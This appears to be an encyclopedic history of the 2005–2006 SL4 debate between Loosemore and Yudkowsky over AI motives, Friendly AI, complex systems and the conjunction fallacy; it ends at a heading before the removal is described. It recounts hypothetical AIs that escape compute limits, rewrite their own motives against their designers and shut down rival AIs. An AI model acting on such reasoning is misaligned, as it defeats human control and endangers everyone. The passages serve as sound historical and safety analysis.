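# The Loosemore–Yudkowsky dispute and Richard Loosemore's removal from the SL4 mailing list, 2006

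## The SL4 list, the two men and their first argument, 2005

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued through 2005 and 2006 on SL4, an email discussion list. They disagreed about how a machine as capable as a human being would behave, and whether anyone could make sure beforehand that it would behave well. The argument ended there in August 2006 with Loosemore's removal from the list. Its later stages concerned mathematics and the psychology of human reasoning, but the first was about what a machine would want if it could choose its own motives.

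### The list and the Institute

SL4 grew out of the Extropians list, an older forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top level on a scale Yudkowsky devised to rate how startling ideas about the future are. Members assumed that machines might one day greatly exceed human intelligence, and argued about what would follow. Yudkowsky ran the list and was one of its main debaters, and much of the discussion was about his own research programme.

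The readership was small and unusually well informed. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, posted often. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote there, and *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is another member's reply to him. *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira's interview with Goertzel, covers the early days of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to think and learn across domains as people do) and includes a chapter on the enthusiasts on the Extropians list and SL4.

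In a typical exchange from August 2005, Phil Goetz suggested that people could keep an AI from outthinking them by giving it much less computing power than a human brain has. Chris Paget objected that the AI might make its own code efficient enough to escape the limit. Särelä (2005), in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI*, answered that some problems may have no efficient solution, however clever the solver, and doubted that each generation of hardware would design the next in half the time. This was amateur work in the good sense, with people reasoning in public about questions that hardly any university department then studied.

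Former readers remember SL4's moderation differently. One said that too little moderation and a great deal of repetition were among the list's worst faults. Another remembered moderation so intolerant of sloppiness that LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky later founded, seemed friendly by comparison. They could both be right, since a moderator can let threads run for weeks and still be short-tempered about what he considers bad thinking.

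Loosemore was not the first to attack the Institute's ideas on the list. Hibbard (2003) had done so two years earlier in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, part of a discussion that split into many threads. Goertzel thought the real division in that discussion was between people who expected one AI design to improve itself very quickly after a radical insight and people who expected true AI to arrive gradually.

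The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an anonymous profile from November 2005, describes it as a non-profit organisation that aimed to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI and turn that theory into working software. Both goals rested on a belief that the future would depend heavily on the structure of the first AI to pass human intelligence. An error in the theory would therefore have very serious consequences, and someone who thought the theory rested on a mistake had good reason to say so forcefully.

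Loosemore presented himself on the list as a cognitive scientist and rested part of his case on that training. He brought two main ideas to the argument, one about motivation and one from the study of complex systems. He set out the second from September 2005 onwards, and it led him to conclude that absolute guarantees of friendliness are impossible (Loosemore, 2006, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*).

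### Friendly AI and utility functions

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a technical essay nearly as long as a book, applied the term "Friendly AI" to AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such a system is Friendly if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky meant outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, however the machine produced it, rather than a copy of human friendship instincts.

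The definition covers the first such system and all its successors, and Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to quickly surpass human ability. He therefore ruled out relying on the AI to stay unintelligent or to believe something false, because both would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force, so safety had to depend on its goals. In one scenario he discusses, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone without any malice.

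The usual formal picture of a goal is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. An agent with such a function compares its possible actions by their expected utility. For an action *a*, the agent takes each outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies the utility of that outcome by its probability given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an AI scores one point for each paperclip in existence. It can keep its goal and expect a million paperclips, or rewrite itself to love postage stamps and expect a thousand paperclips and a great many stamps. It scores both options by its current goal, which gives no points for stamps or for any joy it might later take in them. Keeping the goal scores a million and changing it scores a thousand, so the AI keeps it.

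Much of the 2005 argument turned on whether this little calculation describes a real mind.

### Loosemore's post of 17 August 2005

Loosemore had already made an optimistic case about AI motives on the list and drawn several objections, which he answered together in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005). He began by assuming that a "seed AI", a first AI able to improve itself, would have an intelligence and, underneath it, a motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels driven to do and what gives it pleasure. The default motive would be curiosity, without which the machine "just lies in the crib and dribbles". He said that as a cognitive scientist he had reasons to think this architecture necessary, but he did not give them.

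Loosemore next distinguished between being subject to a motive, as a hungry animal is, and thinking about the motive with full knowledge of the mechanism that produces it. He thought that people who argued about what AIs would want kept shifting from one to the other, and he cited a message from Brian Atkins as an example. Atkins was close to the Institute and had spoken for it as "we" in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (Atkins, 2000).

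Atkins objected that an AI may have full access to its own goal system and understand it perfectly, and still have no desire to change it, because its desires come from that system. He put the paperclip calculation into words by asking where, in the running of its software, an AI that wants only to make paperclips decides to override that goal. He answered that it never does, "because that isn't what it wants".

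Loosemore replied with an example from his own life. Under stress he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, then regretted it. Given the choice, he would permanently switch off his "anger module". He said this wish "came from pure self-knowledge", not from a new module opposed to the old one. He argued that past some threshold of understanding, a mind's original wiring no longer fully governs its motives. An AI, unlike a parent, could switch off such a module. Its final motives would emerge from a feedback loop between what it understood and what it changed, and its starting motives would quite probably not determine them. He still drew on the idea of an AI that repairs its own motives years later, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

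The post centres on a thought experiment. A new AI reads widely about motivation in humans and machines, then examines its own design and finds that its only motivation is curiosity, with no morality or compassion. It notices that it likes the feeling curiosity gives it, and that a module produces this feeling. Then it wonders what other pleasures would be like. It does not yet desire to be compassionate, because nobody built that desire in, and is only speculating about feelings it could install. But it could install any of them, and could even make paperclips its greatest joy. So it asks which experiences it would like to make pleasurable. Loosemore wrote that the moment the first AI has this thought will be the hinge point in the history of the solar system, and he proposed calling it the Rubicon.

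Loosemore thought the AI would see that its possible motives fall into two classes, much as infinite series do in mathematics. Some series converge, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on approaches 2, and others grow without limit. In his view, the universe holds a few rare and fragile sentient beings, including the AI, and a vast amount of disordered junk. Divergent motives, such as making paperclips or axe-murdering, could so consume the AI that sooner or later it wipes out all sentience, on purpose or by accident. A convergent choice installs compassion for sentient beings and lets that compassion limit every later experiment with motives. Loosemore argued that the AI could not stay neutral, because setting no limits on its future motives would already be a divergent choice.

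He thought the AI would choose compassion. It would understand that its thinking and feeling were products of the sentient beings who came before it, and would side with them. But he denied that this outcome was a law of nature and said only that, "with no criteria either way", the AI would be "slightly inclined" towards the convergent choice.

Loosemore also claimed that an AI that started out with violent motives would discover them, see that it could switch them off, and face the same choice. If it never became lucid enough for that, it was not on its way to superintelligence and would thrash about the laboratory until someone shut it down. Another AI might still choose badly and win, and Loosemore answered that the first compassionate AI would have to shut down all its rivals until it could redesign them to be compassionate too. Everyone's fate would then depend on a single AI's decision.

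### What tips the choice?

The anger example proves less than Loosemore wanted. He was surely right that regret did not require a new module, but it did depend on existing ones. He regretted shouting because he already loved his son or wanted to be a patient man. A father who fully understood his anger module but had no affection for the boy would go on shouting. Loosemore could use self-knowledge to identify which part of himself was causing the shouting, but he saw it as a problem because of motives he already had.

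The example does show that a mind with several conflicting motives may well edit itself, and that an outsider who had only a list of its starting motives might not foresee the result. Human beings are like that, and an AI might be. Atkins, however, had described a machine with a single goal. Loosemore dismissed that machine as a "red herring", saying it lacked self-knowledge, although Atkins had described it as having self-knowledge. It would have been better to argue that nobody could build a general intelligence around one explicit goal. Loosemore later argued something similar, but he based it on complex systems rather than motivation.

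The curious AI is a harder case. If it has no criteria either way, nothing favours compassion even slightly, because even a slight inclination needs a source. The post suggests that the convergent choice guarantees the AI won't be responsible for ending sentience, but that matters only to an AI that would mind being responsible. It also says that the AI owes its existence to sentient creatures, but that matters only if the AI cares about such debts. Human beings, for example, owe their existence to natural selection and still use contraception. The comparison with infinite series doesn't help either. Convergence is a property of the series itself, whereas Loosemore sorted motives by their effects on sentient beings, as someone who already cared about sentient beings would. A love of paperclips, once locked in, would limit all future choices of motive as firmly as compassion would.

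Loosemore passed over a better candidate than these. His AI does have a motive when it decides, because nobody has switched off its curiosity. Living minds are probably more interesting than a planet of paperclips, so a curious machine has some reason to keep them. This may be why the story is appealing. But a curious machine could still harm the creatures it studies, as researchers do with laboratory mice. And if curiosity tips the choice, the starting motive determines the result after all, as Atkins argued, so the designers would need to choose that motive with great care.

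Yudkowsky, the list's founder, had once held and given up an idea related to Loosemore's. In August 1999, in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, he wrote that it should be fairly hard to design a bad AI that posed a serious threat, because machines with oddly wired motives could not reach superintelligence. Loosemore's claim that a violent AI would never get out of the laboratory is very nearly the same. By December 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky was calling the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake from earlier in his life. Loosemore's version was more modest, since he did not claim that benevolence was inevitable.

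A draft chapter by Yudkowsky (2006) for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, dated a year after Loosemore's post, contains a reply that fits the post well, though he was answering people who thought Friendly AI impossible. They reasoned that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and so would break any constraint. Yudkowsky answered that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred that people not die. The argument applies equally to good and bad goals, so a paperclip-maker would refuse a pill that made it compassionate, just as a Friendly AI would refuse the murder pill.

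Both men wanted a machine that could correct its makers' errors. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and would redesign itself if someone found a better philosophy. But he thought somebody would have to design that capacity, while Loosemore hoped that enough self-understanding would supply it.

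On that question Atkins and Yudkowsky had the stronger case, at least for any AI whose choices follow from what it already values. Loosemore's conclusion gave some reason for hope, but it was too modest for an engineer to rely on. If "slightly inclined" means a 60 per cent chance of compassion, and the first AI settles the matter for everyone, there is a 40 per cent chance that it chooses otherwise, which by his own account would put every sentient being in severe danger.

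The argument from motives did not settle Loosemore's doubt about the picture of a mind as a tidy goal with a calculator attached. He raised that doubt directly with Yudkowsky on 7 September in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005). He declined to answer Yudkowsky's latest message line by line and turned to what he called the background issue. He wrote that he had until then despaired of explaining it exactly in anything shorter than a book.

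## Loosemore's complex-systems argument against Bayesian AI and guaranteed friendliness

In the end Loosemore needed only a few pages. They appear in Part 2 of his "Collected Writings", a set of earlier messages that he posted to SL4 in August 2006. Loosemore was attacking Bayesian AI, an AI whose basic operations update probabilities on evidence according to Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. He took Yudkowsky to be planning a machine of this kind. His argument runs as follows:

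1. Take many simple units, let them exchange messages and adapt, and switch the system on. Usually the result is chaos, and sometimes the system locks up. In a few cases it shows orderly large-scale patterns that nobody appears able to derive mathematically from the rules for the units. Loosemore called these systems Complex, with a capital C to separate them from the merely complicated.
2. A working AGI has to form new concepts from experience and connect them to things in the world. That takes many adaptive parts acting on one another, so a working AGI would almost certainly be Complex.
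3. Designers of a Bayesian AI want the whole machine to reason well about probabilities, so they build it out of small mechanisms that do the same. But the behaviour of a Complex system seldom resembles the rules for its parts.
4. The designers therefore cannot know that Bayesian parts will make a Bayesian whole until they have built a complete machine and let it grow up in a real environment.
5. Nor can they know beforehand that the machine will be friendly. Absolute guarantees are impossible, and looking for them is a waste of time, though "other indications of Friendliness" might be available.

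Loosemore expected such a machine to fail slowly. With a few well-organised pieces of knowledge from its programmers, it might work well for a while, then gradually stop working. He compared this to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which seem to fit in any small patch but not over a large area.

He also appealed to experience. Speaking through an imaginary complexity theorist, he said that researchers had studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and had never seen one behave the same way at both levels, though he cited no survey of those systems. He argued that a Bayesian AGI would be a "freak", and that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis, was a reason not to believe in freaks.

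Bayesian updating is an awkward target for this argument because a chain of exact updates, however long, gives the same result as a single update on all the evidence. Suppose the odds of rain are 1 to 4. The barometer falls, which is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, so the odds become 2 to 4. Dark clouds appear, which are three times as likely before rain whatever the barometer does, so the odds become 6 to 4. Someone who learned both facts at once would multiply the original odds by six and also get 6 to 4.

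Loosemore partly accepted this. His imaginary theorist concedes that the Bayesian core may be as predictable as an ordinary program, but says the trouble lies in the machinery around it that learns, forms concepts and connects them to the senses. This argument was stronger. Fifty yes-or-no questions have about a quadrillion combinations of answers, so a machine reasoning about an ordinary room will generally have to approximate, and approximations need not combine so neatly.

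### Conway's Game of Life

To show how little the rules for the parts may reveal, Loosemore pointed to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells change together, one generation at a time:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Any other live cell dies.
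- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Any other dead cell stays dead.

Here are five live cells, marked #, and the next four generations:

```
Start      1          2          3          4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
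```

After four generations the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. Players call it a glider. It moves across the grid even though the rules include no shapes or motion. Each cell stays in place and switches on or off according to a count of its neighbours.

Loosemore said that there "does not exist" a function that takes in the rules and gives out descriptions of all the regular forms, including the "glider guns" that produce one glider after another. He relied on the view, which he associated with mathematics since Kurt Gödel, that many systems are impossible to solve regardless of effort. Gödel proved in 1931 that formal systems rich enough for arithmetic leave some truths unprovable.

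Loosemore was very nearly right about a fully general method. Patterns in Conway's Game of Life can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Alan Turing's work on computability therefore implies that no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

But the diagram above proves how one pattern, the glider, behaves. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so a glider that has moved one cell diagonally after four generations will do so again after the next four, and on an otherwise empty grid it will travel forever. People found gliders by playing the game, which suits Loosemore's view of how to study such systems, but once they had found one, they could predict exactly what it would do.

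Some guarantees cover every pattern in Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell needs three live neighbours to come alive, so live cells can spread by at most one cell per generation in any direction. This holds even for patterns whose fate nobody can work out. Loosemore's inference that unpredictable details make guarantees impossible therefore fails. The designer of an AI is also better placed than someone faced with an arbitrary pattern, because the designer can look for a system that can be proved to behave as intended and reject those that are hard to prove anything about.

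It is less clear whether friendliness could be proved in the way the speed limit can. The speed limit concerns only cells and generations, which the rules already define, whereas friendliness concerns human beings, a world outside the program and an idea of benefit that nobody had formalized. A proof could show that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions about its surroundings, but the specification or the assumptions could still be wrong. That is a good reason to distrust absolute guarantees, but it doesn't depend on Loosemore's argument, because it applies to simple programs as much as to complex ones.

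Loosemore argued that guarantees of friendliness are impossible if working AGI systems are Complex. In a postscript he said he was not claiming that a full Bayesian AGI *must* be complex, only that there were overwhelming indications that it would be. He conceded that "at the end of the day, it might not be the case." He therefore had a strong suspicion that guarantees are impossible, but no proof.

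### AIXI and the epicycles

At the end of his main statement, Loosemore quoted one of Yudkowsky's replies. In it, Yudkowsky agreed that real intelligence has subtleties that standard Bayesian decision theory leaves out, but bet that if Loosemore named three, he could describe how AIXI would produce them "given infinite computing power".

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It combines expected utility maximization with Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction. The agent considers every computer program that could have generated its observations so far and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It uses these weighted programs to predict the results of each possible course of action, then picks the course with the highest expected reward. No physical computer can do this exactly, because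 there are infinitely many programs to consider, some never finish running, and no general test can identify those.

Loosemore thought Yudkowsky had unintentionally supported his argument. Ptolemaic astronomers explained the planets' irregular motions with epicycles, small circles whose centres move around larger ones. They too could have invited critics to name an irregularity and promised to reproduce it by adding enough circles. They could have kept that promise even though the planets do not move that way. In Loosemore's view, Yudkowsky had mistaken a formalism that approximately describes intelligence for the mechanism underlying it.

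Loosemore's argument is an excellent warning to psychologists, but it has less force against engineers. An engineer can use any mechanism that works, as aeroplane designers did when they gave up flapping wings, whereas an astronomer has to find the mechanism that is already there.

Still, the assumption of "infinite computing power" leaves out most of what an engineer needs to know. Yudkowsky was defending the claim that the Bayesian description is broad enough to cover intelligent behaviour, which could be true even if Loosemore was right to doubt that a finite machine made of Bayesian parts would ever achieve it. AIXI cannot settle Loosemore's doubt, because the difficulties he had in mind arise from the shortcuts a finite machine must take.

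### The proposal of October 2005

If nobody can derive an AGI's behaviour from its design, the obvious alternative is to build systems and observe how they behave. Loosemore proposed this in October 2005. Michael Wilson, another list member, quoted him at length in a reply on 24 October, *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*.

Loosemore wanted a development environment that let researchers quickly build many different systems and study the effects of changing their local mechanisms. He also wanted to test the separate motivational system he had described in August. Researchers would give small artificial minds different motives, put them together in simple virtual worlds, and observe how stable they were, whether they cooperated and how they responded to threats. They might also track the creatures' "thoughts" for signs of breakdown. Loosemore dismissed demands for proof. "Proofs are for mathematicians,"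 he wrote, and he compared proving something about an AGI to proving that no tree could naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf.

Everyone is confident about the tree, though nobody could prove it. Wilson answered that this shows only what sort of AGI to build. In Wilson's view, a formally verifiable AGI would resemble software more than an organism, and computers are better suited to running formal software than to simulating living things. This was a fair reply to the analogy, but Wilson had no such AGI to show, and Loosemore had asked Bayesians for a working system rather than an assurance that one was possible.

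Wilson also accused Loosemore of attacking a straw man. Loosemore had criticised a "logic approach" that builds a machine on the reasoning people can observe in themselves. Wilson said that nobody on SL4 worked that way, except possibly the team behind Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. The Institute's published design supports Wilson on this point. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides a mind into five layers, which are code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, and it puts deliberation at the top rather than at the foundation. But the same work describes general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of interdependent specialised processes, and a complexity theorist like Loosemore would expect such a system to have exactly the problems he predicted.

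Wilson also said the approach was not new. People had been experimenting with mixtures of simple interacting mechanisms for at least two decades, and his several examples included John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules compete and evolve. He added that thousands of neural network projects had come and gone, some with rhetoric much like Loosemore's. Loosemore had overstated his case in writing that "we have never tried such an approach before". In a later paper on complex systems, AI and what he called theoretical psychology, he said that people had tried something similar on a few occasions, with quick and impressive results. He could fairly claim that his plan to vary the mechanisms systematically across many systems was unusual, since most researchers spent years on one design.

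Wilson's most serious objection concerned safety. He found the experiments on motives not unreasonable in themselves and close to what Goertzel had favoured. But he called the plan "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic", and said that trying to design a stable, Friendly motivational system by trial and error "will probably get everyone killed". The danger lies in relying on lessons from small, harmless creatures in a toy world when building a much larger system. If, as Loosemore argued, the behaviour of the whole cannot be derived from the parts, researchers have little reason to assume that motives which were stable in a small mind will stay stable in a powerful one. His observation that the same large-scale patterns recur across very different complex systems offers a partial answer, since experimenters might discover regularities they could rely on, but he would have needed to show that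 good behaviour is one of them.

### Complexity as an explanation

Loosemore later explained more exactly that he feared a working mind might depend on a few odd low-level mechanisms that mean nothing at the level of thoughts and concepts, and that no designer would think to include. Researchers who kept improving a sensible-looking design could then be stuck for good, believing they only needed to work harder. He thought they would never find clear evidence of their mistake. This fear is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because every disappointment in AI would fit it, as would decades of slow progress.

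Yudkowsky criticized a related habit in two essays of August 2007. In *The Futility of Emergence* he objected to offering "emergence" as an explanation, because someone who says that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about it. He accepted saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows. *Say Not "Complexity"* recounts a conversation with a young programmer, Marcello, about how an AI might teach itself to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello suggested that the AI needed "complexity" to do it. Yudkowsky stopped him, and the two later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, so that they would remember the gap.

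Neither essay mentions Loosemore, and the criticism fits him only in part. He used "complexity" to mark a place where he thought designers were unaware of their own ignorance, not to explain intelligence. This is close to how Yudkowsky wanted people to use "magic". But Loosemore also firmly concluded from the label that guarantees were impossible, and he needed a specific model of the machine to support that conclusion.

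### Trained neural networks

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which resemble Loosemore's crowds of simple, adaptive units more closely than a Bayesian design does. Engineers specify the units and the training procedure, then find out largely by experiment what the trained network can do. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. This shift is consistent with Loosemore's argument. Individual neurons, however, are proving easier to interpret than many researchers expected. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*,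 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in an open model, and a second model used them to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, although facts still tended to depend on many neurons. This is progress in understanding the components, but a safety guarantee would have to cover the behaviour of the whole network in situations nobody has tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposed checking whether such explanations hold up on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot.

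## The quarrel over the conjunction fallacy and the removal, May to August 2006

By the spring of 2006 Loosemore and Yudkowsky were arguing about human reasoning. An SL4 thread had turned to forecasts of future technology, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and to how well anyone can judge their probability. Yudkowsky posted a section of a book chapter he was drafting, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006).

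The chapter introduces heuristics and biases, the research programme that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. Its researchers look for errors people make systematically and infer the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that would produce them. One such error is the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone. This violates probability theory, because every case of A and B is also a case of A.

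### Linda and the flood

The best-known demonstration concerns an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second answer. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut they called representativeness. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description seem to fit her better.

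Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, replied on 3 May that the students were probably answering a different question. In ordinary talk, people constantly fill in what a speaker leaves out. Someone who hears "a bank teller and a feminist" set against "a bank teller" will quite likely take the second to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Suppose that of 100 women who fit the description, five are bank tellers, and four of those five are active feminists. "A bank teller and a feminist" then describes four women, while "a bank teller" describes five on the strict reading but only one on Loosemore's, which would make the students' answer right.

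Loosemore saw that this explanation did not fit another experiment in the draft. One group of students rated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that drowned more than 1,000 people. Another group rated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave higher probabilities, although the first description includes the second. Each group saw only one description, so neither could interpret it in light of the other. Loosemore suggested that the first group thought only of ordinary floods, which in their experience rarely killed so many, while the second group assumed the link between the earthquake and the flood and estimated the probability of a deadly earthquake.

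This is good psychology, but the students still made an error. A forecaster who is asked about floods from any cause and forgets earthquakes gives too low a probability. No student contradicted himself, so the error was a failure of imagination rather than logic, though for a forecaster that may be the more serious fault. The draft dated 31 August describes a similar experiment in which professional analysts gave a higher probability to a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland.

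In May, Loosemore offered his readings as possibilities to be tested, and added that somebody might already have tested them. His larger complaint was about how Yudkowsky's side would use such experiments. If researchers believed that thought should consist of probability judgments, and that the human mind was a badly designed attempt at them, he argued, they might scorn abilities they needed to understand to build an AGI. The same worry lay behind his complex-systems argument, but here he applied it to the designers.

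He also denied that the fallacy discredited forecasts like Kurzweil's. He agreed that if a forecast depends on several events all happening, its author must multiply their probabilities. Seven independent events that each have a 90 per cent chance will all happen only about 48 per cent of the time. But a futurist may instead be offering several partly independent routes to one result, and each extra route makes that result more likely. Seven independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give about a 52 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Yudkowsky's chapter makes much the same point, that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will, so the two men disagreed less here than their tone suggested.

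### Had anyone tested it?

Tversky and Kahneman had already tested Loosemore's reading of Linda in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), which Yudkowsky's draft cited. They changed the plain option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, which is almost the wording that Loosemore thought a careful questioner would use. Fewer people then made the error, but 57 per cent still did. So Loosemore's reading probably explains some of the original answers but cannot explain most of them.

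In 2004, Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson tried another way of blocking it. They listed "A and not B" as a separate option alongside "A" and "A and B", which left people little reason to read "A" as "A and not B". Many people still chose "A and B".

Yudkowsky first answered that Loosemore's idea was an old one, "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday", and that Loosemore should read the literature before inventing interpretations. This was fair on the narrow point. The August draft goes further, saying that the fallacy has survived every experimental test meant to disprove it. That claim was too strong even in 2006, because Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer had reported in 1999 that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". They also found that the error became much rarer when they asked how many of a group of women like Linda were bank tellers and how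 many were feminist bank tellers. Like Loosemore, they thought the supposed error often reflects an intelligent guess at what the questioner means.

Hertwig and Kahneman then tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published the results in 2001. The error persisted in some of the "how many" versions and weakened in others, and the two sides still disagreed about why. In 2010, Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that small payments reduced the error and that letting people consult one another reduced it greatly. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the wording of the question and the subject's incentives.

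Why people make the error is a separate question. *The conjunction fallacy*, a paper that derives the usual answer to the Linda problem from a mathematical "theory of hints", mentions the complaint that Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics are "too vague to count as explanations". That complaint would have been a stronger argument for Loosemore than the one he made. He accepted the students' answers as reported, but argued that they came from reading the question in a way that Tversky and Kahneman had already tested.

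Yudkowsky later wrote a more patient account of the matter on LessWrong, which Collins (2019) quotes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. It describes people who dismiss a single unwelcome experiment by supposing that the subjects misunderstood the instructions, and it grants that experiments are open to question. It answers Loosemore's May post better than the reply he got at the time.

### The die

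To rule out such objections, the August draft turns to a problem that does not involve Linda, also from the 1983 paper. A die has four green faces and two red ones. The experimenter will roll it 20 times and write down the colours. The player picks one of three colour sequences and wins $25 if it appears anywhere on successive rolls. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent picked the second sequence.

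Each roll has a 2/3 chance of green and a 1/3 chance of red. Multiplying the chances of the colors in a sequence gives the chance of getting it from a particular starting roll, and accounting for every possible starting roll gives the chance that it appears somewhere in the 20 rolls.

| Sequence | Chance on a fixed run of rolls | Chance of appearing in 20 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| RGRRR | 2/243 | about 12.5% |
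| GRGRRR | 4/729 | about 8.1% |
| GRRRRR | 2/729 | about 4.1% |

The first sequence, RGRRR, is a better bet than the second, GRGRRR, which is clear without any arithmetic. The second is the first with a green in front, so whenever the second appears, the first has appeared too. Choosing the second costs a player about $1.10 on average. It attracts people because most of the die's faces are green, and a third of its letters are green, compared with a fifth in the first. Once Tversky and Kahneman explained that the second sequence contains the first, most of the students they showed this argument to accepted it.

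Loosemore's kind of reading is possible here, but it is very hard to believe that most of the players adopted it. A player who took RGRRR to mean "RGRRR with no green just before it" would be right to prefer GRGRRR, since green is twice as likely as red. Under the rules, however, a green just before RGRRR does not cancel the prize.

Loosemore tried the problem himself and reported the result to the list with some sarcasm. He had forgotten the catch, worked quickly and chosen the second sequence. He explained that he had noticed the different proportions of green and red, but not that the first sequence was shorter. Yudkowsky replied on 25 August that judging by the proportions was the representativeness heuristic "in a nutshell", and that anybody who had read much of the field would have recognised it from the opening chapters.

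He was right about the textbooks. Loosemore's account of his slip is more interesting than either man allowed, because choosing the greener string would have been correct if the two had been equally long. Adding a red sixth roll to the end of RGRRR lowers its chance to 2/729, half that of GRGRRR. Loosemore got the wrong answer by applying a sound rule to strings he had misread. This fits a distinction he had drawn in the same exchange, between shortcuts that are simply bad and shortcuts that belong to a powerful way of thinking but occasionally fail. He claimed that the literature assumed the first. Yudkowsky answered that the standard view was much nearer the second, since a heuristic can often give useful results and its errors reveal how it works. At this point the two men largely agreed about the mind and were arguing about which literature each had read.

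### The researchers Loosemore named

Loosemore had defended his standing by naming researchers. He said he had discussed these issues at length with Mike Oaksford, a colleague at Bangor and Warwick, and less with Nick Chater. In 1987 he had studied Philip Johnson-Laird's work in detail. He also cited Evans and Over, and, from what he called his "limited understanding", Maule and Hodgkinson (2002) and Tetlock and Mellers (2002). Yudkowsky looked up Oaksford and Johnson-Laird, found nothing by them on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know who worked in the field or even which field was at issue.

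He was roughly right about those two. Both are best known for research on deductive reasoning, much of it on a puzzle about cards. The University of Pennsylvania's *Leda Cosmides and the Wason Selection Task* explains that Peter Wason devised it in 1966 to see whether people look for facts that would break a rule of the form "if P then Q". In a common version, the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning E and 7, but most people miss the 7. Oaksford and Chater argued that people's choices make good sense as a way of gathering information under uncertainty. This supported Loosemore's view of human competence, but the argument was itself Bayesian, which made them rather awkward allies against Bayes.

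But Yudkowsky should have checked more than a sample of two before accusing Loosemore of ignorance. Maule and Hodgkinson's article is titled *Heuristics, Biases and Strategic Decision Making*. Mellers had arbitrated a dispute between Hertwig and Kahneman about the same experiment that Loosemore and Yudkowsky were discussing. Loosemore may have known these works only slightly, as he more or less admitted, but he had named people in the right field.

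Even so, Yudkowsky's reading recommendations were sensible. He told Loosemore to read *Judgment Under Uncertainty* and then *Heuristics and Biases*, two large collections of papers. Michael LaTorra had included both in a reading list he posted to SL4 in January 2006, months before the quarrel began.

### The last days of August

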